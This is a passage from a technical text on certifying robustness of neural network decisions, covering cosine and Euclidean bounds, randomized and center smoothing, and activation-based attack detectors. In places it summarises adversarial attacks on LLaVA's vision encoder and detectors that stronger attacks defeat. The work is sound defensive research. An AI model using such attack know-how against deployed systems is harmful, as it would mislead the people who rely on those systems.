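ca − √((1 − c²)(1 − a²)) ≤ s ≤ ca + √((1 − c²)(1 − a²))

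If Δ is larger than α, the embedding could reach the target, so the upper limit is 1. If α + Δ is more than 180 degrees, the lower limit is −1.

For the photograph above, a = 0.28 and c = 0.95, which gives 0.266 ± 0.300, so the similarity to the winning caption could fall to about −0.03 or rise to about 0.57. The original angle is 73.7°, and adding 18.2° makes 91.9°, slightly more than a right angle.

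Schubert derived the same inequality to speed up similarity searches and showed that it is tighter than the one from the triangle inequality for Euclidean distance. In the example, the Euclidean version gives a lower limit of −0.15 instead of −0.03. The Euclidean version is looser because it adds the lengths of straight lines through the inside of the sphere, while the embeddings lie on the surface. Schubert's lower limit averaged 0.31 with angles and 0.24 with Euclidean distances over a grid of possible similarities, counting only cases where neither limit was negative.

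However, the angle bound is a poor way to compare two candidates. Applied to each separately, it allows the winner's score to fall to −0.03 and the rival's to rise to 0.53, which would put the rival ahead by 0.56. No single shift can do both, because the direction that lowers the winner's score most is not the one that raises the rival's most. The true worst case is the lead of 0.16 calculated earlier, which accounts for the similarity between the captions.

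### The nearest-prototype rule

Some heads use Euclidean distance instead of cosine. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, studied classifiers that learn a new class from a handful of examples. The classifier averages the embeddings of each class's examples to get a prototype, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. The boundary between two classes consists of the points equally far from both prototypes. For an embedding g whose nearest prototype is c₁, the distance to the boundary with c₂ is

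(‖g − c₂‖² − ‖g − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

With g = (0.8, 0.3), c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), the distance from g to the boundary between the two classes is (1.13 − 0.13)/2.83 ≈ 0.354. A shift in g shorter than this distance therefore cannot change the decision between them.

Pautov and colleagues print the formula with ‖c₂ − c₁‖ squared, apparently by mistake. In the example, the printed version would give 0.25, which is a safe underestimate. But when two prototypes are less than 1 apart, it overestimates the distance, so a certificate based on it could be unsound.

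They also apply the formula only to the two closest prototypes, which can miss a nearer boundary. Suppose an embedding lies at 0 on a line, with prototypes at 0.5, 0.55 and −0.6. The boundary between the two closest prototypes, 0.5 and 0.55, is at 0.525, but the boundary between 0.5 and −0.6 is at −0.05, less than a tenth as far away. A sound certificate must use the smallest distance over all rivals, as with captions.

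### When length matters

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of activations, but many heads also respond to their length. Suppose a head uses the two coordinates of an activation as class scores and adds biases (fixed constants) of 0 and 0.5. The activation (3, 1) produces scores of 3 and 1.5, so the head chooses the first class. If a perturbation shrinks the activation to (0.3, 0.1), the scores become 0.3 and 0.6, and the head chooses the second class. The decision changes even though the two activations point in the same direction and have a cosine similarity of 1.

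Euclidean distance detects this change. For any linear head, the distance from an activation to the boundary between classes y and k is the difference between their scores divided by ‖w_y − w_k‖, where w_y and w_k are the weight vectors for the two classes. In the example, this distance is 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06, which is less than the 2.85 the activation moved.

Without the biases, shrinking the activation would shrink both scores by the same factor, so the first class would still have the higher score, but its probability would change. Scores of 3 and 1 give the first class a softmax probability of 0.88, while scores of 0.3 and 0.1 give it 0.55. If an application sends any answer with a probability below 0.8 to a person for checking, it would send only the second, even though the two activations have a cosine of 1 and the top class is the same.

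Researchers disagree about how much useful information a vector's length carries. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) recommends cosine similarity when the pattern of features matters more than their overall scale, but warns against discarding length when it encodes confidence or signal strength. *Magnitude Matters* (2025) points out that a sentence embedding's length can reflect word frequency or the number of words, which have little to do with meaning, but may also indicate how specific the sentence is. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains that training with cosine similarity assumes length is irrelevant to the task, while training with the dot product lets the encoder use it.

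Whether cosine similarity can guarantee the same decision depends on the input the head receives. Cosine ignores length, which doesn't matter if the encoder scales its embeddings to length 1. But if the head receives unscaled activations and has biases, two activations with a cosine of exactly 1 can differ in length and lead to different decisions.

### Large shifts with no effect

Two activations can be far apart and still produce the same decision. Suppose a head uses only the first two of three coordinates. The activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) are 50 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.04, but the head gives both the same scores.

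Many directions in activation space have no effect on the decision. With 10 classes and a linear head, the decision depends only on the differences between scores, and nine of these differences determine the rest. If the activation has 768 coordinates, at least 759 independent directions leave these differences unchanged, so a perturbation can move the activation any distance along them without changing the decision.

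A shift in the activations can change the scores without changing the decision, as long as it doesn't cross the decision boundary. For image changes of length up to 0.75, Xia and colleagues certified the correct class for 63.6% of ImageNet photographs, but could guarantee a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the original and perturbed CLIP embeddings for only 0.8%. They explain that many shifts reduced the similarity without crossing a decision boundary. Their classification head also transforms the embedding before comparing it with the classes, which may account for part of the difference.

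A rule that rejects every large shift would therefore raise many false alarms. When the head is available, comparing its scores before and after a perturbation avoids these false alarms for the inputs tested.

### Activations at a hidden layer

Later layers can magnify a small difference between two hidden-layer activations enough to change the decision. For example, the activations (1, 1) and (1, 1.02) are 0.02 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.99995. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts the first coordinate from the second and multiplies the result by 100, it outputs 0 for the first activation and 2 for the second. A head that classifies values below 1 as "cat" and values above 1 as "dog" would classify the first as "cat" and the second as "dog".

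Small increases can compound across layers. If each of five later layers can triple a difference, a shift of 0.01 can grow to 2.43. A guarantee based on a hidden layer therefore needs an upper limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much each later layer can stretch a difference. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, so the guarantee must account for information that bypasses the chosen layer, since two inputs could match there while differing elsewhere.

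The problem is harder when a language model follows the encoder, because no short formula describes where the model's answer changes. Xia and colleagues tested how well LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, classifies photographs when an attack targets its vision encoder. One encoder they tried was TeCoA, which its developers had trained on attacked images.

| Encoder | Average cosine under attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
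|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.437 | 92.4% | 3.8% |
| TeCoA | 0.626 | 88.2% | 29.0% |
| Original, smoothed | 0.600 | 92.4% | 87.2% |

TeCoA kept its embeddings slightly closer to the originals than the smoothed encoder did, but LLaVA's accuracy was 58 points lower with TeCoA. Xia and colleagues suggest that training on attacked images had shifted TeCoA's embeddings away from those the language model learned to use. That cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA was still 88.2% accurate with TeCoA when the images weren't attacked. The averages also don't show whether the embeddings moved in directions that affect LLaVA's answers. Xia and colleagues certify only the encoder in these experiments and measure the language model's accuracy empirically.

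### Are the cosines themselves arbitrary?

Some networks can be rescaled so that the cosines between their activations change greatly while their predictions stay the same. Steck and colleagues showed how this happens in a recommender system that gives each user and each item an embedding and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two embeddings. For example, two items with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, every dot product between a user and an item stays the same, but the two items become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98.

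The regularization penalty determines whether training rules out this rescaling. If the penalty applies only to the predictions, all the rescaled versions are equally good solutions. When the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. If the penalty applies separately to the user and item embeddings, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model produced very different patterns of similarity between the items.

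Multiplying a hidden layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves a network's output unchanged. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a small CIFAR-10 network, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others gave about 37% of images a different nearest neighbour, again without changing any prediction. Cain suggests whitening the activations before comparing them, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. This makes the cosines independent of the original choice of coordinates, but it does not show which differences affect the head's output.

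Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, argues that the problem lies in how people train the embeddings. Rescaling usually changes the embeddings' lengths, so training methods that require every embedding to have length 1, such as those used for CLIP and many sentence encoders, rule it out. Bouhsine accepts that the criticism applies to models trained with ordinary dot products, and that scaling their embeddings to length 1 after training does not fix the problem.

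Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because stretching one coordinate and shrinking another can leave an embedding's length unchanged. Suppose every item embedding is (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), to two decimal places. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps every length at 1 but changes the cosine between the two kinds of item from 0 to 0.5. This counterexample requires an unusual arrangement of embeddings, and the proof's conclusion should normally hold with many varied items.

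In practice, cosines often track meaning. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) acknowledges that the usual training of language models does not determine the geometry of their activations, but cites evidence that this geometry is often close to one in which cosine is informative. How well cosine tracks meaning depends on the encoder. *Magnitude Matters* notes that many language models' embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so almost any two have a high cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tests an encoder's geometry to determine when cosine is reliable.

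Whichever side of this debate is right, a fixed cosine threshold such as 0.95 does not guarantee the same decision. The captions example used embeddings of length 1, as Bouhsine recommends, and still needed a cosine of 0.998. With unscaled activations, a fixed threshold can also give different results for two versions of the same network. Suppose a layer's activation is (1, 1, 0) before a perturbation and (1, 0, 1) after it. The "cat" score is the first coordinate plus the second, and the "dog" score is the first plus the third, so the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". The cosine is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.95 correctly flags the change. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged. But the activations become (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and their cosine rises to 0.990, so the change passes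 the same threshold even though the answer still changes from "cat" to "dog".

A threshold calculated from the head's weights changes with the rescaling. For a linear head without biases, the sine of the angle to the boundary is the margin divided by ‖h‖ ‖w_y − w_k‖, where h is the original activation. The critical cosine is 0.866 in the first version of the network and 0.9975 in the second. The measured cosines, 0.5 and 0.990, are below those limits, so the test does not certify the decision in either version.

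## Why can a small measured distance miss the worst perturbation?

A threshold calculated from the head is useful only if the engineer also knows the largest shift that an allowed perturbation can cause. Random tests usually underestimate that shift by a wide margin, because very few directions cause a large shift when an input has many coordinates. A deliberate search gets closer, but it may still miss the worst case.

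### Random and worst-case directions

Take a linear score s(x) = w · x + b for an input with d coordinates, and a perturbation δ of length ε.

1. The perturbation changes the score by w · δ, which equals ε‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ.
2. The change is largest when δ points the same way as w. Then cos θ = 1 and the score changes by ε‖w‖.
3. If δ points in a random direction, cos θ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so cos² θ averages 1/d.
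4. A random perturbation therefore typically changes the score by ε‖w‖/√d, which is 1/√d of what the worst one does.

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, so the factor is about 388. The table shows how rarely a random perturbation of such an image flips a linear decision, even when it is much longer than the shortest one that flips the decision.

| Length of the random perturbation, as a multiple of the shortest harmful one | Chance that it flips the decision |
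|---|---|
| 10 | less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ |
| 50 | about 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| 200 | 2.6% |
| 388 | 16% |

Even with random perturbations 50 times as long as the minimum needed to cause a failure, an engineer would need more than 200 trillion trials, on average, to see one. Someone who knows w can write down a harmful perturbation immediately. Brau and colleagues observe that in real networks, too, harmful perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance unless they are large.

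Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version of this result. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, the shortest harmful perturbation that combines only m random directions is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so a search limited to those directions can still find a relatively small harmful perturbation.

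They also extended the proof to curved decision boundaries, provided the curvature is small. They tested the prediction on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and values of m from d down to d/100. The average measured length was always within 10% of the predicted one. Their evidence is weaker for purely random noise, where m = 1. The proof then requires a much flatter boundary, and they checked flatness only by looking at two-dimensional slices, which seemed flat enough for m = d/1000. The factor of 388 is therefore exact for a linear score but only a rough estimate for a deep network.

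The gap is smaller for an embedding than for a single score, because an embedding can move in many directions. Over a small enough ball, the network is nearly linear, so a perturbation δ moves the embedding by about Jδ, where J is a matrix with one row per embedding coordinate. If the embedding has k coordinates, the worst shift is between √(d/k) and √d times the typical random shift. It is near √(d/k) if the embedding is about equally sensitive in all k directions, and near √d if one direction dominates. For the image above and k = 768, the worst shift is between 14 and 388 times the typical one.

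Suppose random noise typically moves a unit-length embedding by 0.02, so its cosine similarity to the original is 0.9998. If the network stays nearly linear over the ball, some perturbation of the same length moves the embedding by at least 0.28, which lowers the cosine to 0.96 or less. The photograph in the captions example needed a cosine above 0.998, so it would typically pass random tests and still not be safe.

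### What a run of successful trials supports

Random trials do support a statement about probability. Suppose an engineer draws n perturbations independently from some distribution, and none of them causes a failure. A failure can be a changed label, or an embedding that moves further than a chosen limit. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

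p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. After 1,000 successful trials, the limit is 0.3%.

Random trials bound the failure rate only for the distribution that the engineer sampled. A thousand trials with random noise give no bound for fog, JPEG compression or a perturbation that someone chooses. In the linear example, far fewer than 0.3% of random perturbations flip the decision at 50 times the shortest harmful length, but some perturbations within that length still do.

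The confidence level also applies to only one test at a time. An engineer who calculates a separate 95% limit for each of 1,000 photographs should expect up to 50 of those limits to be wrong. Very small failure probabilities also require many trials. For a single photograph, showing that the failure probability is below one in a billion requires three billion trials without a failure, which takes 35 days at 1,000 images per second.

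### A statistical check for aircraft systems

US aviation guidance accepts a failure probability of up to 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to use neural networks under such requirements. Their method checks each output as it appears and passes doubtful ones to a human expert, rather than trying to approve a whole network.

1. The network classifies the input it has received, which someone may already have altered.
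2. The method draws 1,000 random inputs from a small region around that input, changing each pixel value by at most ε.
3. It counts how many of the 1,000 get the same label as the received input.
4. If the count is above a threshold, it accepts the output. Otherwise it flags it.

The idea is that a correctly classified image should have neighbours with the same label, while an adversarial image should have many neighbours that the network classifies correctly. Katz and colleagues chose ε and the threshold separately for each class, using correctly classified images and versions of them altered by one standard attack. They tested the method on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, using other images altered by the same attack. The table compares the results for one classifier, a ResNet, with those of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an older detector that examines the network's activations.

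| Class | Genuine images accepted | Attacked images flagged | Genuine accepted by LID | Attacked flagged by LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% | 76% | 54% |
| Ship | 88% | 96% | 79% | 57% |
| Horse | 65% | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% | 74% | 52% |

Counting labels caught far more attacked images than LID did. For cats, however, it sent about half of the correct answers to the expert and still accepted 9% of the attacked images. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these results as a whole fall short of aerospace standards.

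They are more hopeful about a second version, which sorts outputs into genuine, adversarial and unknown. They report a 100% detection rate for frogs and suggest that this could be enough for the highest certification level. But the 100% is the share of genuine frogs that the method accepted (and the share of its "adversarial" verdicts that were right). It recognised only 86% of the attacked frogs. The test also included only 183 genuine frogs. By the 3/n rule, accepting all 183 shows only that the method wrongly rejects fewer than about 1.6% of such images, a limit far above one in a billion.

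Katz and colleagues call an accepted output "certified", but it isn't a certificate in the sense used here, because the method does not claim that every input in the region gets the same label. An output can pass even when some of the 1,000 samples disagree. The error rates were measured against only one attack, with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. An altered image well inside the wrong class's region would have neighbours with the same wrong label. The same is probably true of many images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, but the experiment removed all of these from the test set.

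### Why an attack is still optimistic

A successful attack proves that the property doesn't hold, because it produces an allowed input that breaks it. If an attack fails, such an input may still exist, because the search may have missed it.

Xia and colleagues ran two attacks on the same smoothed encoders. Both attacks had full access to the encoder and were designed to minimise the cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings. The second adapts its step size, which generally makes it a better search. The table shows the share of images whose cosine similarity stayed above 0.5 for CLIP, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an added module that makes the encoder less sensitive to noise.

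| Largest allowed change (Euclidean length) | First attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 79.8% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 34.2% | 0.6% |

At most 5.4% of images keep a cosine above 0.5 at a length of 8, though the first attack alone would suggest that four in five do. Both columns use the same encoder and allowed changes, so the entire difference comes from the search. For SigLIP 2, a similar encoder from Google, the share at this length fell from 80.0% to 2.4%. A better attack could lower these figures further, and no number of attacks can show that the remaining images are safe.

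The two attacks agree at a length of 1, where neither pushed any image below 0.5. This doesn't prove that no perturbation can, because both attacks could be missing the same ones. At a length of 0.75, the true share of images that no perturbation can push below 0.5 could be anywhere between the 0.8% that Xia and colleagues certified and 100%. The attack results suggest that it is much nearer 100%, but that conclusion relies on a judgement about how good the attacks are.

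The result of an attack also depends on its objective. Xia and colleagues used the same kind of attack to test an ImageNet classifier built on the CLIP encoder. Under the stronger attack, the classifier was still 86.6% accurate at a length of 8, almost exactly as accurate as at a length of 0.5. This is partly because many large shifts are harmless. But the attack was designed to move the embedding away from its starting point rather than to change the label. An attack aimed at the label might have lowered the accuracy much more, so 86.6% is a weak estimate of the classifier's worst-case accuracy.

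### Different images with nearly equal activations

Some perturbations move an image's activation almost exactly onto that of an unrelated image. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took pairs of images, a source and a guide, and altered the source so that its activations closely matched the guide's. They changed no colour value by more than 10 out of 255, and the altered images still looked like the source to a person.

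The test used more than 20,000 pairs of source and guide images and a late hidden layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The altered image's activation was often the nearest neighbour of the guide's. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, 71% of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, and in GoogLeNet, a different network, 87% did. The altered images' activations had also moved far from those of their sources. Only 8% were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average.

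Sabour and colleagues altered each source image to match a guide image's activations, without targeting any particular label. In 100 random pairs, CaffeNet still never gave the altered image the source's label, and gave it the guide's label 95 times. Other networks gave it the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

These networks date from the first half of the 2010s, but newer ones have the same weakness. In Xia and colleagues' tests of LLaVA, three attacks changed each colour value by at most 16 out of 255 and got the unprotected model to name the attacker's chosen class for 78% to 81% of the images.

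Because of collisions like these, a small distance between the activations of two inputs is poor evidence that the inputs show the same thing. A system that looks for duplicate photographs by comparing embeddings could match a picture of a dog with an altered picture of a bus. Collisions also cause a problem for systems that never receive the original image and have to assess an altered one by whether its activations look normal.

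### Detectors of unusual activations

The distances discussed so far compare an altered input with its original, but a system in use often has no original. Researchers have therefore built detectors that measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data and flag the input if the distance is large.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much activations normally vary in each direction. They averaged the training activations of each class to get a centre μ, and calculated one covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread around the centres. The squared distance from an activation h to a class is then

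(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class. For example, suppose activations have two unrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An activation that differs from the centre by 5 in the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, which is quite ordinary. One that differs by 5 in the second has a distance of 5 and would stand out. The Euclidean distance is 5 in both cases.

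The full detector combines scores from several layers and adjusts the input slightly before scoring it. Lee and colleagues tested it by giving photographs of house numbers to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the detector flagged 96% of the house numbers, while a detector based on the highest softmax probability flagged 32%.

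They also tested the detector on images altered by four attacks, and reported the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. For the same ResNet, the detector scored between 91.6% and 99.9% when they tuned it on examples of the attack it would face. When they tuned it only on the simplest attack, its score on another attack, DeepFool, fell from 91.6% to 78.1% for that ResNet and from 95.7% to 72.2% for a network trained on house numbers. Scores on the other two attacks fell less.

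*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores classes and found that it detects unusual and attacked images almost as well as the original. The paper takes this as evidence that the score doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is. If so, the detector responds to how unusual an activation is, rather than to whether the decision has changed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports good results for the Mahalanobis distance on out-of-distribution images, but warns against concluding that it is always a better measure of confidence than the highest softmax probability.

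Surprise adequacy is a related measure that software testers use to choose inputs that differ from the training data. One version takes the distance from a new input's activation to the nearest training activation with the same predicted class. It then divides this by the distance from that training activation to the nearest one of any other class. If the first distance is 2 and the second is 4, the surprise is 0.5. A high value means the input is unlike the examples of its predicted class, or close to the border with another class.

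All these detectors assume that harmful inputs have unusual activations, but many harmful inputs don't. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that most attacked images had activations close to those of real images from the attacker's target class. Sabour and colleagues compared each altered image's activation with those of the guide's natural neighbours, using a statistical model of the region around the guide and a separate test based on angles. By both measures, the altered images looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood. A detector that checks only whether that layer's activations are close to normal ones can do little to distinguish such images from normal inputs.

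The high scores in Lee and colleagues' experiments come from attacks on the classifier alone. Attacks designed to evade the detector too have since defeated detectors of this kind. Brau and colleagues describe this as a common pattern, in which a defence works against known attacks until someone finds a stronger or better-tuned attack. Detectors can still be useful for catching images of house numbers among images of animals, or attacks that ignore the detector. But an engineer who adds a detector still has to deal with the worst case, which now means showing that no allowed input both changes the decision and gets past the detector, and a good score on a sample of attacked images isn't enough to prove that.

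## Can randomized smoothing bound the distance for every perturbation?

Randomized smoothing can bound the distance for every perturbation in a Euclidean ball, but only for a modified version of the network and with a small probability of error. The modified version runs the original network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and combines the outputs. Two nearby images have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so the combined output cannot change abruptly between them.

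The random trials in the previous section could only bound how often a random perturbation causes a failure. Smoothing uses random samples to estimate the network's average output under noise. A proof then bounds how much that average can change under any perturbation in the ball.

### Smoothing a classifier

To smooth a classifier, an engineer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each noisy copy and picks the most common class. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, build on a result that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. If a noisy copy of x gets the label "cat" with probability p, then for any image within distance ε of x the probability is still at least

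Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The formula describes the worst classifier that has probability p at x. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, with "cat" on the near side. The noise along any direction has standard deviation σ, so the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the image by ε towards the boundary reduces this distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε. Dividing the new distance by σ and applying Φ gives the new probability.

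With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.64 away, so "cat" keeps its majority up to that distance, which is the certified radius. At a distance of 0.25, the probability of "cat" is at least 0.78. The calculation uses only the network's answers, so it works for a network of any size or design. But it covers only yes-or-no properties, such as whether the label is "cat", and bounding the distance between outputs needs further work.

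### Center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein wanted a method for outputs that have no majority class, such as images or the boxes a face detector draws. Their smoothed network outputs the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few extreme outputs don't affect the result much, because they can lie outside the ball.

The proof turns the distance into a yes-or-no property, which is whether a noisy output lies within distance R of c, the smoothed output for the original image. If enough of the original image's noisy outputs do, Cohen and colleagues' bound guarantees that more than half still do for every image within ε. For ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, just over Φ(0.5), or 69%, is enough. The smoothed output c′ for any such perturbed image is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of that image's noisy outputs. The ball of radius R around c holds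 more than half of them, so the two balls must share a point, and the ball around c′ has a radius of at most R. By the triangle inequality, c and c′ are therefore at most 2R apart.

Finding the exact centre can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein pick the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. Cosine distance obeys only a looser triangle inequality, in which the distance between two points can be up to twice the sum of their distances to a third. With the version of the method they use for large outputs, this raises the factor to 10.

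A factor of 10 in cosine distance is only about a factor of three in angle, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle. If the ball has a radius of 10 degrees, its cosine distance is 0.015. Ten times that is 0.15, which corresponds to 32 degrees. Using the angle itself as the distance gives three times 10 degrees, or 30. Kumar and Goldstein also tested their method with angles, on networks that compress and reconstruct small images, and found trends similar to those for their other distances.

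One test of a face detector covered perturbations of up to twice σ, with lengths from 0.1 to 0.5. The median guaranteed overlap between the boxes before and after a perturbation stayed above 80% over 50 photographs, though up to half of the photographs may have had a weaker guarantee.

In most experiments, the method used 10,000 noisy samples to choose the centre and a million to certify it, but for the face detector it used 5,000 and 10,000. Each example took between one and three minutes on a single graphics card. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence. More samples allow a larger ball, but with a million samples and the paper's usual settings, the certified length can't exceed about 2.8σ. Beyond that, the required share of noisy outputs is so close to 100% that the samples can't establish it.

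### Averaging the embeddings

Embeddings are vectors, so one can simply average them. In the few-shot classifier described earlier, Pautov and colleagues replace the encoder f with a smoothed encoder g, whose output is the average embedding over all noisy copies of the image. They prove that g changes at a limited rate:

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ (0.80/σ) ‖x′ − x‖

The number 0.80 is √(2/π), rounded, and it comes from a bound on the slope of g. In a direction v of length 1, the slope is the average of f(x + n)(n · v) over the noise n, divided by σ². Every embedding f(x + n) has length 1, so the size of the slope is at most the average of |n · v| divided by σ². Since n · v is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, that average is 0.80σ, and the bound is 0.80/σ. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels or embedding coordinates.

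With σ = 0.5, changing an image by 0.25 therefore moves its smoothed embedding by at most 0.40. To certify a decision, Pautov and colleagues divide the distance from g(x) to the decision boundary by 0.80/σ. That distance was 0.354 in the earlier example with two prototypes, so with σ = 1, the value they mostly used, no change to the image smaller than 0.44 could alter the answer.

The exact value of g cannot be computed, so its distance to each prototype is estimated from samples. Squaring the distance from a noisy average to a prototype gives a result that is slightly too large on average, because the sampling error adds to it. The method avoids this by drawing two separate batches of noise, subtracting the prototype from each batch's average, and taking the dot product of the two differences. The errors in the two batches are independent, so their product averages to zero.

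The experiments used 500 images from each of three datasets (birds, small photographs and CIFAR images). Each image started with 1,000 samples, and more were added until one prototype was clearly the nearest. For between 1.2% and 3.8% of images, no prototype was clearly the nearest after 500,000 samples, so the method gave no answer. With five classes and the usual confidence setting, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.6% per image. Certifying a bird photograph with a small encoder of four convolutional layers took 0.04 seconds with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

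### A lower limit on the cosine

Xia and colleagues average embeddings in the same way, but their theorem gives a lower bound on a cosine, and the bound depends on how stable the particular image's embedding is under noise. The original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image, z = f(x), stays fixed throughout the proof.

1. Give any image t a score S(t) = (1 + cos(f(t), z))/2. The score is 1 if the embedding of t points the same way as z and 0 if it points the opposite way.
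2. Let Ŝ(u) be the average of S(u + n) over the noise n. If the noisy copies of x have an average cosine of 0.9 with z, then Ŝ(x) = 0.95.
3. As u moves in a direction v of length 1, the slope of Ŝ is the average of S(u + n)(n · v), divided by σ².
4. Suppose the average score at u is p. The slope is steepest if the score is 1 for the noise that reaches furthest in the direction v and 0 for all other noise. It is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.
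5. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The slope of Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is the product of the two, so φ cancels and the result is at most 1/σ.
6. Moving from x to an image x′ within distance ε can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) by at most ε/σ. This means Ŝ(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − ε/σ).
7. Let f̂(x′) be the average embedding of the noisy copies of x′. Because z is fixed, the average cosine of those copies with z equals f̂(x′) · z, which is 2Ŝ(x′) − 1.
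8. An average of vectors of length 1 has a length of at most 1. To get the cosine between f̂(x′) and z, one divides f̂(x′) · z by that length, which can only raise a positive number.

Together these steps give

cos( f̂(x′), f(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − ε/σ ) − 1

The last step fails for negative numbers, since dividing −0.1 by 0.5 gives −0.2. The theorem therefore needs a condition that Xia and colleagues omit: the right-hand side must be at least zero. The omission makes little practical difference, because a negative limit on the cosine would be useless.

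If σ = 0.5 and the average noisy cosine is 0.9, rescaling the cosine to the range 0 to 1 gives 0.95, and Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. For ε = 0.25, subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 1.145, and Φ(1.145) = 0.874. Converting back to the cosine scale gives a lower limit of 2 × 0.874 − 1, or about 0.75.

| Largest change to the image (ε) | Guaranteed cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.125 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
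| 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.82 | 0 |

Solving for ε gives the radius within which the cosine stays at or above 0.5:

σ( Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(0.75) ) = 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674) = 0.485

The transformation in step 5 gives a much tighter bound because Φ⁻¹ accounts for how the maximum slope of Ŝ changes as Ŝ falls. The slope is at most 0.40/σ overall, but at most 0.10/σ when Ŝ is 0.95. A proof that assumed a slope of 0.40/σ everywhere would guarantee a cosine of only 0.50 at ε = 0.25.

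### Which embeddings the theorem compares

The theorem compares the smoothed encoder's embedding of the perturbed image with the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered one. It does not bound f(x′), the original encoder's embedding of the perturbed image, so an encoder certified this way has no guarantee if it is deployed without smoothing.

This choice of embeddings is also why the guaranteed cosine at ε = 0 is 0.90 instead of 1. The smoothed and original encoders can embed even an unaltered image differently, and the bound includes that difference. The comparison is useful when a head was built for the original embeddings and the engineer wants it to give the same answers with the smoothed encoder.

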